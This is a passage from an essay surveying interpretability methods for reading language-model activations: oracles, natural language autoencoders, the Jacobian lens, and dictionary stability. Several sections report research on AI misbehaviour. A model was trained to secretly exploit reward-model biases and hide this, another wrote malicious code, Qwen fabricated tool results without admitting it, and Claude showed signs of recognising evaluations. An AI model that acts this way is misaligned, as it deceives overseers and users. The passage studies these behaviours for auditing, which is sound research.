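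LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, trains a model to answer questions about activations. As Barez and colleagues describe it, each training example consists of an activation, a question and an answer. The researchers give the target model an instruction and record its activations in the conversation that follows. Since they know the instruction, they know something that the activations should contain, and another language model can write a question about it and the correct answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the assistant is going to talk about quantum mechanics. The question is how the assistant engages the user, and the answer is that it presents logical paradoxes about quantum mechanics.

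Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (*Activation Oracles*, 2025) added other kinds of training, such as classifying texts and predicting the words around an activation. They call the resulting models activation oracles and report that each addition improved the answers on tasks unlike the training tasks. One test used a model trained to play Taboo, where it gets the user to guess a secret word, such as "tree", without saying it. The oracle named the aim of the game and the word.

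This is less conclusive than it sounds because, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out, an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and then answer from that text. In Taboo, the clues are meant to let players guess the word, so an oracle that recovered "it has a trunk and leaves" could guess "tree" from the clue alone. One way to avoid this is to read the activation just before the model starts its reply, when it has not yet given a clue.

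Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained oracles and found that rewording a question changed their scores by about 10 per cent. When asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle confidently made up a story about memorable brand names. Some oracles trained heavily to reproduce text ignored the question and tried to reproduce the text instead. A question can also suggest its own answer. If researchers ask whether a model represents the user as Russian, the oracle's "yes" may just be a plausible guess. *Doc2LoRA* reports a failed attempt to reproduce LatentQA from its published code and model.

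### From activation to text and back

Oracles also need training examples with known answers, which researchers rarely have for the contents of an activation. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) do not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make two copies of the target model. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and tries to produce the original vector. The closer it gets, the better the text counts as being:

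score = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt vectors) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

If always guessing the mean gives an error of 10 and the reconstructor's error is 3, the score is 0.7. This is the fraction of variance explained, the same kind of measure Templeton and colleagues used for their dictionaries. During training, the verbalizer writes several texts about an activation and becomes more likely to write texts like the one that led to the best reconstruction. The reconstructor improves at the same time.

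The score does not require readable English. In early experiments, some verbalizers began to produce garbled text while their scores kept rising. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked it to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. In later training, a penalty kept the verbalizer from straying too far from the style of these summaries. Training on the summaries alone gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8 for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

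In one example, Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the verbalizer's text already mentioned a rabbit, which the model then used as its rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text, along with related words. They had the reconstructor turn both versions into vectors and steered the model with the difference between the two vectors. The steering worked about half the time, though some of the new endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

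### Finding a hidden motive

In the hardest test in which researchers knew the hidden content, an AI agent had to discover why a version of Haiku 3.5 behaved strangely. They had given the model a secret motive by first training it on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. They then taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal this.

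Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with an NLA but no access to the training data found the motive 12 to 15 per cent of the time. Agents without an NLA found it less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes but not the idea of exploiting reward models.

The verbalizer, however, started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights contained what that model had learned about the Oxford study. An activation that was only about chocolate might have been enough to make it write about biased reward models. An auditor can use the lead wherever it came from, but the source matters to anyone who wants to know what the activation means. One result suggests that the activations did more than trigger what the verbalizer already knew. An NLA for a later layer, which started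 from the same copy, often mentioned particular biases but not reward models. If the idea had come from the verbalizer's weights, we would expect this NLA to mention reward models too.

For other hidden content, nobody knows the right answer. Anthropic reports that NLA texts showed signs of Claude being aware of evaluation in 26 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, compared with less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this measure by rewriting test prompts to be more realistic and steering the model towards or away from awareness of a test. The measure generally moved as they expected. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, reply that it would have moved in the same way if the model's state represented artificial prompts or the usual format of a test instead. So the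 evidence shows that Claude distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but not that it *believes* it is being tested, which is what an entry in Chalmers's thought log would have to record.

### Would a wrong translation score just as well?

Šekrst and Geld's main objection is that a text can pick out an activation without describing it correctly. They imagine a verbalizer that describes a state as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model's decision to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first half of this description. If so, deleting the second half, or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would not change the score. Steering would expose the false claim, because softening bad news and estimating social class should affect the model's answers differently.

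The problem goes further, because the whole text could be in code. Suppose that the verbalizer wrote "mouse" whenever it should write "rabbit", and the other way round, and that the reconstructor had learned to swap them back. Every vector would come out exactly as before, but people would misread every text about rabbits. This works for any reversible way s of rewriting texts. If V is the verbalizer and R the reconstructor, then

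R(s⁻¹(s(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

so a pair that uses the code gets the same score as a pair that does not. Quine's linguist could likewise keep a strange translation of one word by adjusting the others. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, compares the two copies to the players in Lewis's signalling games, where a signal means whatever the sender and receiver have come to use it for.

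Unlike Quine's linguist, researchers can bring in a reader who doesn't know the code. A code that depends on particular English words should fail if somebody rewords the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their paragraphs or translating them into French reduced the score only slightly. Denamganaï had an unrelated model reword the texts of a published NLA. The vector rebuilt from the reworded text moved only 2.1 per cent of the distance to the vector rebuilt from a different activation's text. The rabbit experiment also counts against a code, at least for those words. The researchers chose "mouse" for its ordinary meaning and the model then wrote about mice, whereas under the swapped code the same edit would have pushed it towards rabbits.

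Codes do occur in smaller systems, however. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, trained NLAs on artificial stories and market scenes built from templates, so the correct description was always available. In all five runs with standard training, the texts contained some false claims that were necessary for the reconstruction. A separate reconstructor that had never seen the verbalizer's texts depended on far fewer of these false claims, while the true ones stayed just as useful. So the false wording was a convention between the verbalizer and its original reconstructor. Published NLAs would benefit from the same check, since a pair can develop a code later in training even if it began with ordinary English.

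### The right dynasty but the wrong king

A text in plain English can also be wrong. For a passage about Korea's Joseon dynasty, an NLA may name a king or a historical source that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a passage's theme were true more often than claims about details, and that claims that recurred at several points in the passage were more reliable. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even though the score improved.

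Two experiments suggest why. Denamganaï used the reconstructor as a stand-in for a human reader and had it compare accounts of the same activation. It picked the correct account over one from another conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the two accounts differed in only one claim, it picked the correct one 60.2 per cent of the time. With only 35 of these comparisons, that is about one and a half standard errors above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Denamganaï also had to treat the verbalizer's own text as correct, which it may not always be.

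In a larger experiment, Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims in the texts of a published NLA for Qwen2.5-7B to false alternatives, one at a time. The reconstruction noticeably depended on only about 2 per cent of them. The true figure is probably higher, because the method also missed most cases of a topic that the activations did contain. But the texts scored well even when paraphrased and poorly once Dingeto hid their content words, so the score seems to come mainly from the general topic. Probes were also only about a third as accurate at recovering specific facts as at recovering the general topic, which suggests that many of the details were not in the activation and that the verbalizer had added them.

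### Repeating the prompt

An explanation can also score well by quoting the original passage. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B only the last 12 fragments of the passage, with no explanation, and it scored 0.64. An NLA that read the activations at 12 positions scored about 0.8, and its texts contained, on average, a run of 11 fragments copied from the passage, compared with about three for an ordinary NLA. A score of 0.64 therefore doesn't show that a text contains anything a reader couldn't have learned from the last few words of the passage.

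To test whether NLAs do more than repeat, Bazzani and Mossing looked for things that Qwen3-8B represents but cannot report. They chose a blogger's age, the period a piece of prose dates from, and the native language of someone writing in English. They removed documents that gave away the answer. Qwen3-8B answered more accurately from NLA texts about a few activations than from the document itself with nearly all of the 32 ways of asking.

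Quoting the document could not produce this result, because the document already contains anything that could be quoted. The information must have been in the activations in some form, but the verbalizer may have done part of the reasoning. It was first trained on summaries by a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and those summaries may have taught it to notice clues about authors. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than either when it read the documents directly, so the NLA had not found anything that a better reader would miss.

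In another test, a tool that Qwen needed was broken, and the researchers kept the cases where Qwen made up a result without admitting it. The NLA texts for these passages sometimes contained phrases such as "mock license records". In honest transcripts, the grader wrongly saw signs of fabrication about 1 per cent of the time. Bazzani and Mossing did not use this test to compare different NLAs because the results varied too much between training runs.

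A better reconstruction score can go with a less useful text. During the first 100 of 500 rounds of training, the NLAs became better at revealing when somebody wrote a text and which methods Qwen had used on mathematics problems. They then got worse at both, while the reconstruction kept improving. Rewarding the verbalizer for true claims throughout training didn't solve the problem, because its texts became vague. Fifty rounds of such rewards at the end reduced false claims and did little harm, apart from lowering sensitivity to steering.

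NLAs have not yet proved useful for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing cite later work by Karvonen and colleagues in which NLAs were no better at this than reading the transcript. This is a serious limitation on using the texts as explanations.

### What the text leaves out

The score is based on variance, which is a poor measure of content, so a score of 0.7 doesn't mean that words capture 70 per cent of what a model represents. The topic of a conversation may move an activation vector a long way, while the difference between "delete the files" and "don't delete the files" may move it very little. A text that got the topic right and the instruction wrong could then score very well. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) comes close to treating the score as a measure of content when it describes it as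 how much information survives translation into language.

Dingeto's artificial scenes allow a more direct measurement. Probes read some details correctly from the activations 55 to 72 per cent of the time, but the verbalizer stated them correctly only 15 to 26 per cent of the time. The missing details were often in the activation and easy to put into words, so the verbalizer was at fault. Dingeto proposes training the target model to keep chosen facts readable by a probe, which can then check the verbalizer's text. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, such a probe ranked a true claim above a false one 96 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent without this training. The method covers only facts that researchers choose in advance, and it changes the model they are trying to understand.

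Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that some information can't be put into words. A model may be unable to describe a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour, even when other methods can detect it. NLAs also don't show the arrangement of a model's representations, such as the circle formed by the days of the week, or what the model computes from one layer to the next.

Each of the Claude NLAs reads a single layer at a single position in the text. It needs about 500 fragments of output to describe one activation, so covering every position in a transcript of more than about 10,000 fragments is impractical. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the output needed by averaging activations over neighbouring positions. Averaging helped detect fabricated results, which left signs throughout a passage, but it weakened the signal of the secret word in Taboo, which showed up mostly at the start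 of the reply. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that researchers can reuse an NLA on lightly retrained versions of a model with little loss of reconstruction quality.

### Words that a model is ready to use

The Jacobian lens avoids the problem of reconstruction, because it doesn't train anything to write a description. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, instead measure which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text. They calculate how a small change to an activation h in one layer would affect the final layer's vectors at that position and at every later one. They then average this effect over positions and 1,000 prompts. The result is a matrix J, and leaving out some rescaling, the lens gives each word the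 score

scores = W · J · h

where W is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final vector into a score for each word.

Averaging matters because an activation can raise a word's score for reasons that apply to only one prompt. The invented example below shows how much a step along each of two directions would raise the score for "France".

| Prompt | First direction | Second direction |
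|---|---|---|
| A travel question | 2 | 6 |
| A history essay | 1 | −3 |
| A recipe | 3 | −3 |
| **Average** | **2** | **0** |

The second direction has the largest effect in any single prompt, but only the first generally makes the model more likely to write "France".

When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting deeply, the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. They also tested two models trained to misbehave. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" in a model that exploited the biases of reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in one that tended to write malicious code. These words fit how the models were trained, but "reward" and "bias" could belong to more than one thought, like "kill" and "humans" in Chalmers's example.

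The lens assigns one direction to each word in the model's vocabulary, which gives more directions than the layer has dimensions. Combining enough of these directions could produce practically any activation, so Gurnee and colleagues define the "J-space" as the activations that combine only a few of them, each with a positive weight. The cutoff for "a few" is partly arbitrary. They name the space's role after a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small part of its activity widely available for reasoning and speech.

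Interventions are better evidence for this role than the word lists. Anthropic reports that the model can use the pattern for "France" to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. A pattern that merely made the model likely to write "France" would not need to support all three. When Gurnee and colleagues removed patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional" in some safety tests, the model sometimes behaved in harmful ways that it had not otherwise shown.

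Gurnee and colleagues call the lens imperfect. It covers only concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary, although the researchers have extensions for longer expressions. In roughly the first third of the layers, its output is mostly noise, and in the last few it mainly shows the next word. Even in the layers between, most of the model's features lie outside the J-space, and according to Anthropic, the patterns inside it are smaller in magnitude than other representations. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude struggled with complex reasoning but still wrote fluent, grammatical text and recalled simple facts. The lens therefore shows activity that matters for reasoning, but little about how the model does most of its everyday work with language.

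## Do the labels hold up, and can rival readings fit equally well?

A natural language autoencoder can name the wrong Korean king and still score well. The short labels that researchers give to single features can be wrong in similar ways, and several teams have looked for such failures. Checking labels one at a time also doesn't rule out rival readings. Two researchers could each train a dictionary on the same network, get different lists of features, and still find labels that pass the usual tests for every feature.

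### One unit, two obvious patterns

The random labels that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019 only check the probe. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues described a problem that this check doesn't catch. The sentences that activated a unit most strongly could show a clear pattern in one body of text and an equally clear but different pattern in another. The same thing happened with directions that combine several units.

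Suppose, for example, that a unit's activation is 9 for court cases, 6 for lists of ingredients and 0 for everything else. In a newspaper archive, the highest activations come from court cases, so the natural label is "law". In a collection of food blogs, the natural label is "ingredients". Each label fits the top examples from its own collection but fails on the other collection. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended testing labels on several collections, which would expose the mistake.

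### Good labels for an untrained network

A label can also be right about every text without describing anything the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on randomised versions of those models. One version had the model's weights from before any training. In two others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average and spread, either throughout the model or everywhere except where it turns words into vectors and back. They also included a version that ought to fail, a trained model that received fresh noise each time a word appeared instead of the word's usual vector.

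Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, labelled a sample of 100 features from each autoencoder. Llama was then given texts with some words marked and used the label to judge whether those words activated the feature. The score is the probability that it rates a correctly marked text above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5. For the largest Pythia model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the version that received noise stayed near 0.5. In the smallest models, however, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones.

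A network with random weights still assigns the word "lion" the same starting vector every time, and its layers preserve some of that regularity. An autoencoder can therefore learn a feature that responds to "lion", and "the word 'lion'" is a correct label for it. A high score shows that the label predicts when the feature is active, but not that training produced the feature or that the network uses it.

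Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separates the two cases. They calculated how widely a feature's activation is spread over different words:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Here p₁ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on the first word, and so on. A feature that responds to a single word has H = 0, and one that responds equally to eight words has H = 2.08. In the trained models, H rose from layer to layer. In the randomised models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way, so their features mostly tracked one or a few words. Heap and colleagues conclude that average label scores can't establish whether sparse autoencoders find anything of interest in trained models. They recommend comparing every result with a randomised network.

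Even in a trained network, a feature can track a property of the input without contributing to the output. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024), Abhinav Menon and colleagues trained small models on artificial languages, such as strings of nested brackets, because their rules are fully known. Their autoencoders often learned features that tracked a recognisable property of the input, but changing some of these features hardly affected the model's computation. A label like "number of open brackets" could therefore correctly describe what activates a feature without explaining how the model closes brackets. Menon and colleagues proposed training autoencoders to favour features that do affect the computation.

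### Different starts, different dictionaries

Even if every label is accurate, a second autoencoder might not produce the same features to label. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia-160M, with the same data in the same order. Each had about 33,000 features, and they differed only in their random starting values.

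To compare the two dictionaries, the researchers paired each feature in one with a feature in the other so that the directions matched as closely as possible overall. They measured closeness by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. They counted a pair as shared if its cosine was at least 0.7, both for the directions that detect the feature and for those that rebuild the activations, and if both comparisons picked the same partner. The threshold allows angles of up to about 45 degrees, which is much closer than chance would produce, because two random directions in a layer with hundreds of dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles.

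Only 42 per cent of the features were shared between the two autoencoders. On a layer of the larger model Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features, 30 per cent were shared. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical one had no match in the other eight. Many of these unmatched features had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1. The most similar feature in the other autoencoder responded to fragments inside longer words.

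The result depends a good deal on the type of autoencoder. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of the language model GPT-2 and estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another run. They called a feature stable if that probability was at least 95 per cent and unstable if it was at most 5 per cent. The table compares several ways of keeping the number of active features low and shows how much of the variance in the activations each autoencoder could reconstruct.

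| How the autoencoder limits activity | Stable features | Unstable features | Variance rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total activity | 81% | 0.3% | 83% |
| Learned threshold for each feature | 62% | 3% | 88% |
| Only the 64 most active features count | 52% | 10% | 89% |

The penalty in the first row, also used in the worked example with blue squares, gives much more consistent features but a worse reconstruction, so better reconstruction does not mean more reliable features. More training helps only up to a point. For the method in the last row, the unstable share levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion fragments of text.

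Stability also distinguishes a trained network from a random one better than label scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, although many labels still scored well. In the trained model, removing stable features damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The labels of unstable features also tended to describe superficial patterns. About 39 per cent contained the word "substring", compared with 11 per cent for stable features.

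### No matches and the same vectors

One might conclude that unstable features are just noise, but Gerasimov and colleagues think many of them are different descriptions of the same thing. Take a part of activation space with three dimensions. One dictionary might describe it with the directions

(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1)

and another with

(0.67, 0.67, −0.33), (−0.33, 0.67, 0.67) and (0.67, −0.33, 0.67).

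The closest pairs of features across the two dictionaries have a cosine of 0.67, so by the 0.7 rule the dictionaries share no features. Yet both can rebuild the vector (3, 3, 4) exactly, the first with strengths of 3, 3 and 4, and the second with strengths of about 2.67, 3.67 and 3.67. Anyone who knows one set of strengths can calculate the other.

To see whether this could cause the instability, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost every time, but features from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable features from different runs spanned roughly the same space. This is weaker evidence, because that space took up around 60 per cent of the layer's dimensions by their measure. They do not claim that every unstable feature arises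 this way, but the explanation fits the circle that language models use for days of the week. An autoencoder has to describe that circle with straight directions, which can be placed in many equally good ways.

Gerasimov and colleagues also built new dictionaries from the features most likely to reappear across runs. After some further training, these dictionaries reconstructed the activations almost as well as ordinary ones. Features can therefore be made more stable without making reconstruction much worse, at least if one can train several autoencoders first.

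### Taking Einstein apart

The features an autoencoder finds also depend on the size of its dictionary. A feature in a small dictionary often splits into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. For example, a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, split into one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues argue that autoencoders of any size fail to find a "canonical" set of features, which they define as one that is unique, complete and atomic. A set is atomic if none of its features breaks down into simpler ones.

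One test for completeness moved features from larger dictionaries for GPT-2 into smaller ones. If a feature from the larger dictionary repeats something the smaller one covers, adding it should make the reconstruction worse, because the same information counts twice. If the feature is new, the reconstruction should improve. The test found both kinds. For instance, a dictionary with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", and the closest features in a dictionary of 768 had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. So the smaller dictionary was missing information, not just representing it more coarsely.

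To test whether features can be broken into simpler ones, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions that the first had learned. This "meta-SAE" had to rebuild each direction from a few of 2,304 simpler ones. It rebuilt the direction for Albert Einstein from directions for scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that begin with "E". A language model given only the labels of such parts picked the right feature from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

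This shows that the Einstein direction overlaps with directions for related things, but not that GPT-2 assembles Einstein from them. On average, the meta-SAE used only about four parts per direction and accounted for 55 per cent of the variance, so much of what distinguishes one feature from another is missing. Like the first SAE, it is also trained to keep few entries active, which can produce a feature for "blue square". If that makes the first dictionary unreliable as a list of atoms, it is hard to see why the second should be more reliable. Leask and colleagues say they have not found canonical units and are unsure whether any exist.

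### When simplicity picks out one dictionary

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give the most direct reply in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation vector is a weighted sum of at most K directions, or features, from a dictionary of M. They also assume that the directions are distinct enough and that every combination of K features occurs, with freely varying strengths. Under these conditions, they prove that no dictionary can describe all the vectors exactly with fewer than K features at a time. A dictionary with fewer than M directions would need at least 2K features for some vectors. A dictionary that matches both M and K must be the original, apart from the order of its directions.

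Smith's example of colours and shapes violates the theorem's second condition, since nothing is red and blue at once and every shade of blue has the same strength. It therefore doesn't contradict the theorem, even though six separate features need two entries to describe a blue square (M = 6, K = 2) and nine combined features need only one. Suppose instead that a pale blue square gives (0.5, 1) and a deep blue one gives (2, 1). The combined direction (0.71, 0.71) can rebuild neither, whereas separate features for blue and square rebuild both. So whether the simplest dictionary is the one with meaningful parts depends on how varied the data are.

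Peng and colleagues derived predictions from the theorem and tested them, because the theorem doesn't show that real networks meet its assumptions. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features for two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for tasks such as search. About 70 per cent of the directions in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their directions, compared with at most 15 per cent for principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions along which data vary most.

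They also predicted that features that split would return in large enough dictionaries. The table shows what percentage of words with each beginning activated the feature that best matched "starts with a".

| Features in dictionary | "ah…" | "ab…" | "ap…" | "as…" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100 | 96 | 88 | 99 |
| 2,048 | 100 | 24 | 34 | 39 |
| 131,072 | 100 | 95 | 93 | 98 |

In the middle dictionary, "ab", "ap" and "as" had their own features, and the general feature mostly stopped responding to such words. In the largest dictionary, it responded to them again, alongside the narrower features. The drop in the middle dictionary disappeared when the researchers allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active features as the largest, so splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active features.

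The same reasoning applies to the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Templeton and colleagues found that features for other places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz, had directions close to the bridge feature's. Peng and colleagues suggest that each of these directions includes a shared component for the area, which a larger autoencoder would learn separately. If so, the label "Golden Gate Bridge" correctly describes which texts activate the feature but leaves out the shared component in its direction.

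This is good evidence that dictionaries reflect real structure, and it weakens the argument that splitting makes every dictionary arbitrary. It is consistent with Paulo and Belrose's finding that larger dictionaries overlap less from run to run, because the common features could persist while most of the additional ones vary. The persistence test doesn't apply to features that appear only in the largest dictionary, and nobody knows yet whether the results carry over from embedding models to the internal layers of chatbots.

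### Several algorithms in one small network

The same problem arises with circuits, the groups of connected units that a network uses to carry out a task. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. The networks learned simple logical functions, such as XOR, which gives "yes" if exactly one of two inputs is on. The researchers found several circuits that each reproduced a network's behaviour, several readings of a single circuit, and several algorithms that passed causal tests on the same network.

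A network simple enough to check by hand shows how this can happen. Its inputs x and y are each 0 or 1, and it has two units:

h₁ = ReLU(x + y)

h₂ = ReLU(x + y − 1)

The network computes h₁ − 2h₂ and answers "yes" if the result is above 0.25. On one reading, h₁ means "at least one input is on", h₂ means "both are on", and the network answers "yes" if the first is true and the second is not. On another, h₁ counts the inputs that are on, and the network subtracts two if both are on.

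We can test the readings by copying h₁ from one input to another. When both inputs are on, h₁ is 2. If we put this value into a run where only x is on, the output rises from 1 to 2 and the answer is still "yes". Both readings predict that answer. On one reading, it is "yes" because there is still at least one input and not both. On the counting reading, it is "yes" because 2 − 0 is above 0.25. The readings agree on the answer for every possible swap, but only the counting reading explains why the output rose, so measuring the output as well as the answer gives a reason to prefer it.

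We can add two more units, h₃ = ReLU(x − y) and h₄ = ReLU(y − x), and make the output half of (h₁ − 2h₂) plus half of (h₃ + h₄). If we delete either pair, the output is 0.5 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise, so the network still answers correctly. The network therefore has two circuits for XOR and uses both, so it would be a mistake to ask which one it really uses.

Causal tests provide much weaker evidence if researchers can map a network's activations to an algorithm's variables however they like. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Denis Sutter and colleagues examine tests that use such a map. Researchers change a variable through the map and check whether the network's output changes as it would in the algorithm. Usually the map can only match variables to directions in the network's activations. Sutter and colleagues prove that without such a restriction, and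 under fairly mild assumptions, almost any algorithm can pass these tests as a description of almost any network.

An unrestricted map can carry out the algorithm itself. If the network's activations still contain enough information to recover the input, the map can recover it, calculate the value that the algorithm requires, and choose whichever activation leads to the right output. Sutter and colleagues found such maps even for language models with random weights, which could not do the task. With an unrestricted map, a perfect result on the causal test is therefore not evidence of how the network works. Restricting the map to directions removes this freedom, but researchers then have to assume that the network represents the variables as directions.

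### Missing evidence or no fact to find?

Quine's indeterminacy requires interpretations that are incompatible and fit all possible evidence. Most of the cases above don't meet both conditions. The unit for court cases and ingredients looked different in two collections only because each researcher had seen half of the evidence. Dictionaries from different runs have different entries, but if one has a feature for country names and another doesn't, they don't conflict, since both may be incomplete. A broad feature for base64 is compatible with narrower features for its letters and digits.

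The two sets of three directions come closer to being rival readings that fit equally well, because both rebuild the same vectors and no further measurement of those vectors can favour one set. But a rule converts one set into the other, as with Fahrenheit and Celsius, so they conflict only if somebody labels the direction (1, 0, 0) "deception" and claims that the network represents it separately, since the other dictionary contains no such direction. Looking at how later layers use the vectors can help test that claim. If units in those layers respond to the score along (1, 0, 0) and to no other mixture of the three, that direction has a role that its rivals lack. If the later layers use all mixtures equally, the network does not single out "deception" in the way the label suggests.

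In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that a trained network contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, consisting of the steps it actually computes. On their view, an account that gives the same outputs by other steps would be false, however well it predicts those outputs. They call an account faithful only if its activations are close to the network's own at every layer. This requirement is a good reason to reject many accounts that fit only the outputs, but it does not decide between dictionaries that reconstruct the same activations equally well.

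Autoencoders can also preserve a language model's predictions about equally well while learning different features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues compared autoencoders trained on 5 million, 25 million and 50 million activations with ones trained on 500 million. Even those trained on 5 million preserved the model's predictions almost as well as those trained on 500 million. But in one comparison, using Google's Gemma-2-2B, only 2 per cent of the features learned from 5 million activations strictly matched those learned from the full data. With 50 million activations, 29 per cent did. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the features learned from less data come to match those learned from more as the data grow, but their proof assumes that all the best solutions contain the same features, which good reconstruction does not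 establish.

Simplicity helps more here than it did with Armstrong and Mindermann's chess player. Researchers can count a dictionary's entries and how many are active at a time, and Peng and colleagues show that this can single out one dictionary if their assumptions hold. But a unique dictionary only determines which directions to label. As Pierucci and colleagues point out, researchers can reliably locate and manipulate a representation without being able to say what it means. Even if every autoencoder found exactly the same direction for fish and whales, we would still have to decide whether it means "fish" or "finned sea animal". This kind of disagreement is the closest in this section to what Quine had in mind, and none of the experiments on dictionaries provide evidence about it.

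### Choosing a dictionary for a purpose

Perhaps researchers don't need a single correct decomposition. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, and Leask and colleagues advise trying several sizes and choosing one that suits the task. For example, a small dictionary can be enough to tell whether a text is about chemistry, but distinguishing individual elements requires a larger one. Méloux and colleagues also consider the possibility that an explanation need not be unique, as long as it lets people predict and control the network.

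This defence is convincing where the decompositions differ only in detail or emphasis, just as a road map and a river map can both be accurate. But if one account predicts that removing a feature will change an answer and another predicts that it won't, at most one is right about that intervention, whatever purpose the accounts serve. In their survey, Barez and colleagues distinguish "ambitious" interpretability, which aims to understand mechanisms completely, from a "pragmatic" kind that concentrates on safety tasks. Several useful but incomplete dictionaries may be enough for pragmatic work, but not for ambitious work.

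Even some safety tasks need more than a useful selection of features, particularly those that aim to show that a model does *not* represent something. Failing to find a feature about deceiving users in one dictionary shows little, because another run might have produced it. Training more dictionaries helps only if the feature turns up reasonably often. Suppose a researcher trains five dictionaries in independent runs. A feature that appears in half of all runs will be absent from all five about 3 per cent of the time, but one that appears in only 5 per cent of runs will be absent from all five 77 per cent of the time.

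## Can meanings be compared across systems that are built differently?

Two dictionaries for the same network describe the same activations, but separate networks have no activations in common. One may have 768 units in a layer and another 4,096, and nothing links the tenth unit of the first to the tenth unit of the second. No two brains have the same neurons either, yet we assume that most people mean roughly the same thing by "dog". If meaning depends on what happens inside a system, it isn't obvious what justifies that assumption.

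### Concepts as places in a space

In 1989, the philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that closeness in a network's activation space captures similarity of meaning. On this view, known as state-space semantics, a concept is a point or region in the space, and *dog* is similar to *cat* because their regions are close together. *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (Fodor and Lepore, 1999) discusses one of his illustrations, a space for faces. Each dimension stands for a property such as nose width, so faces that look alike end up near each other. Churchland thought the real face space probably has at least twenty dimensions.

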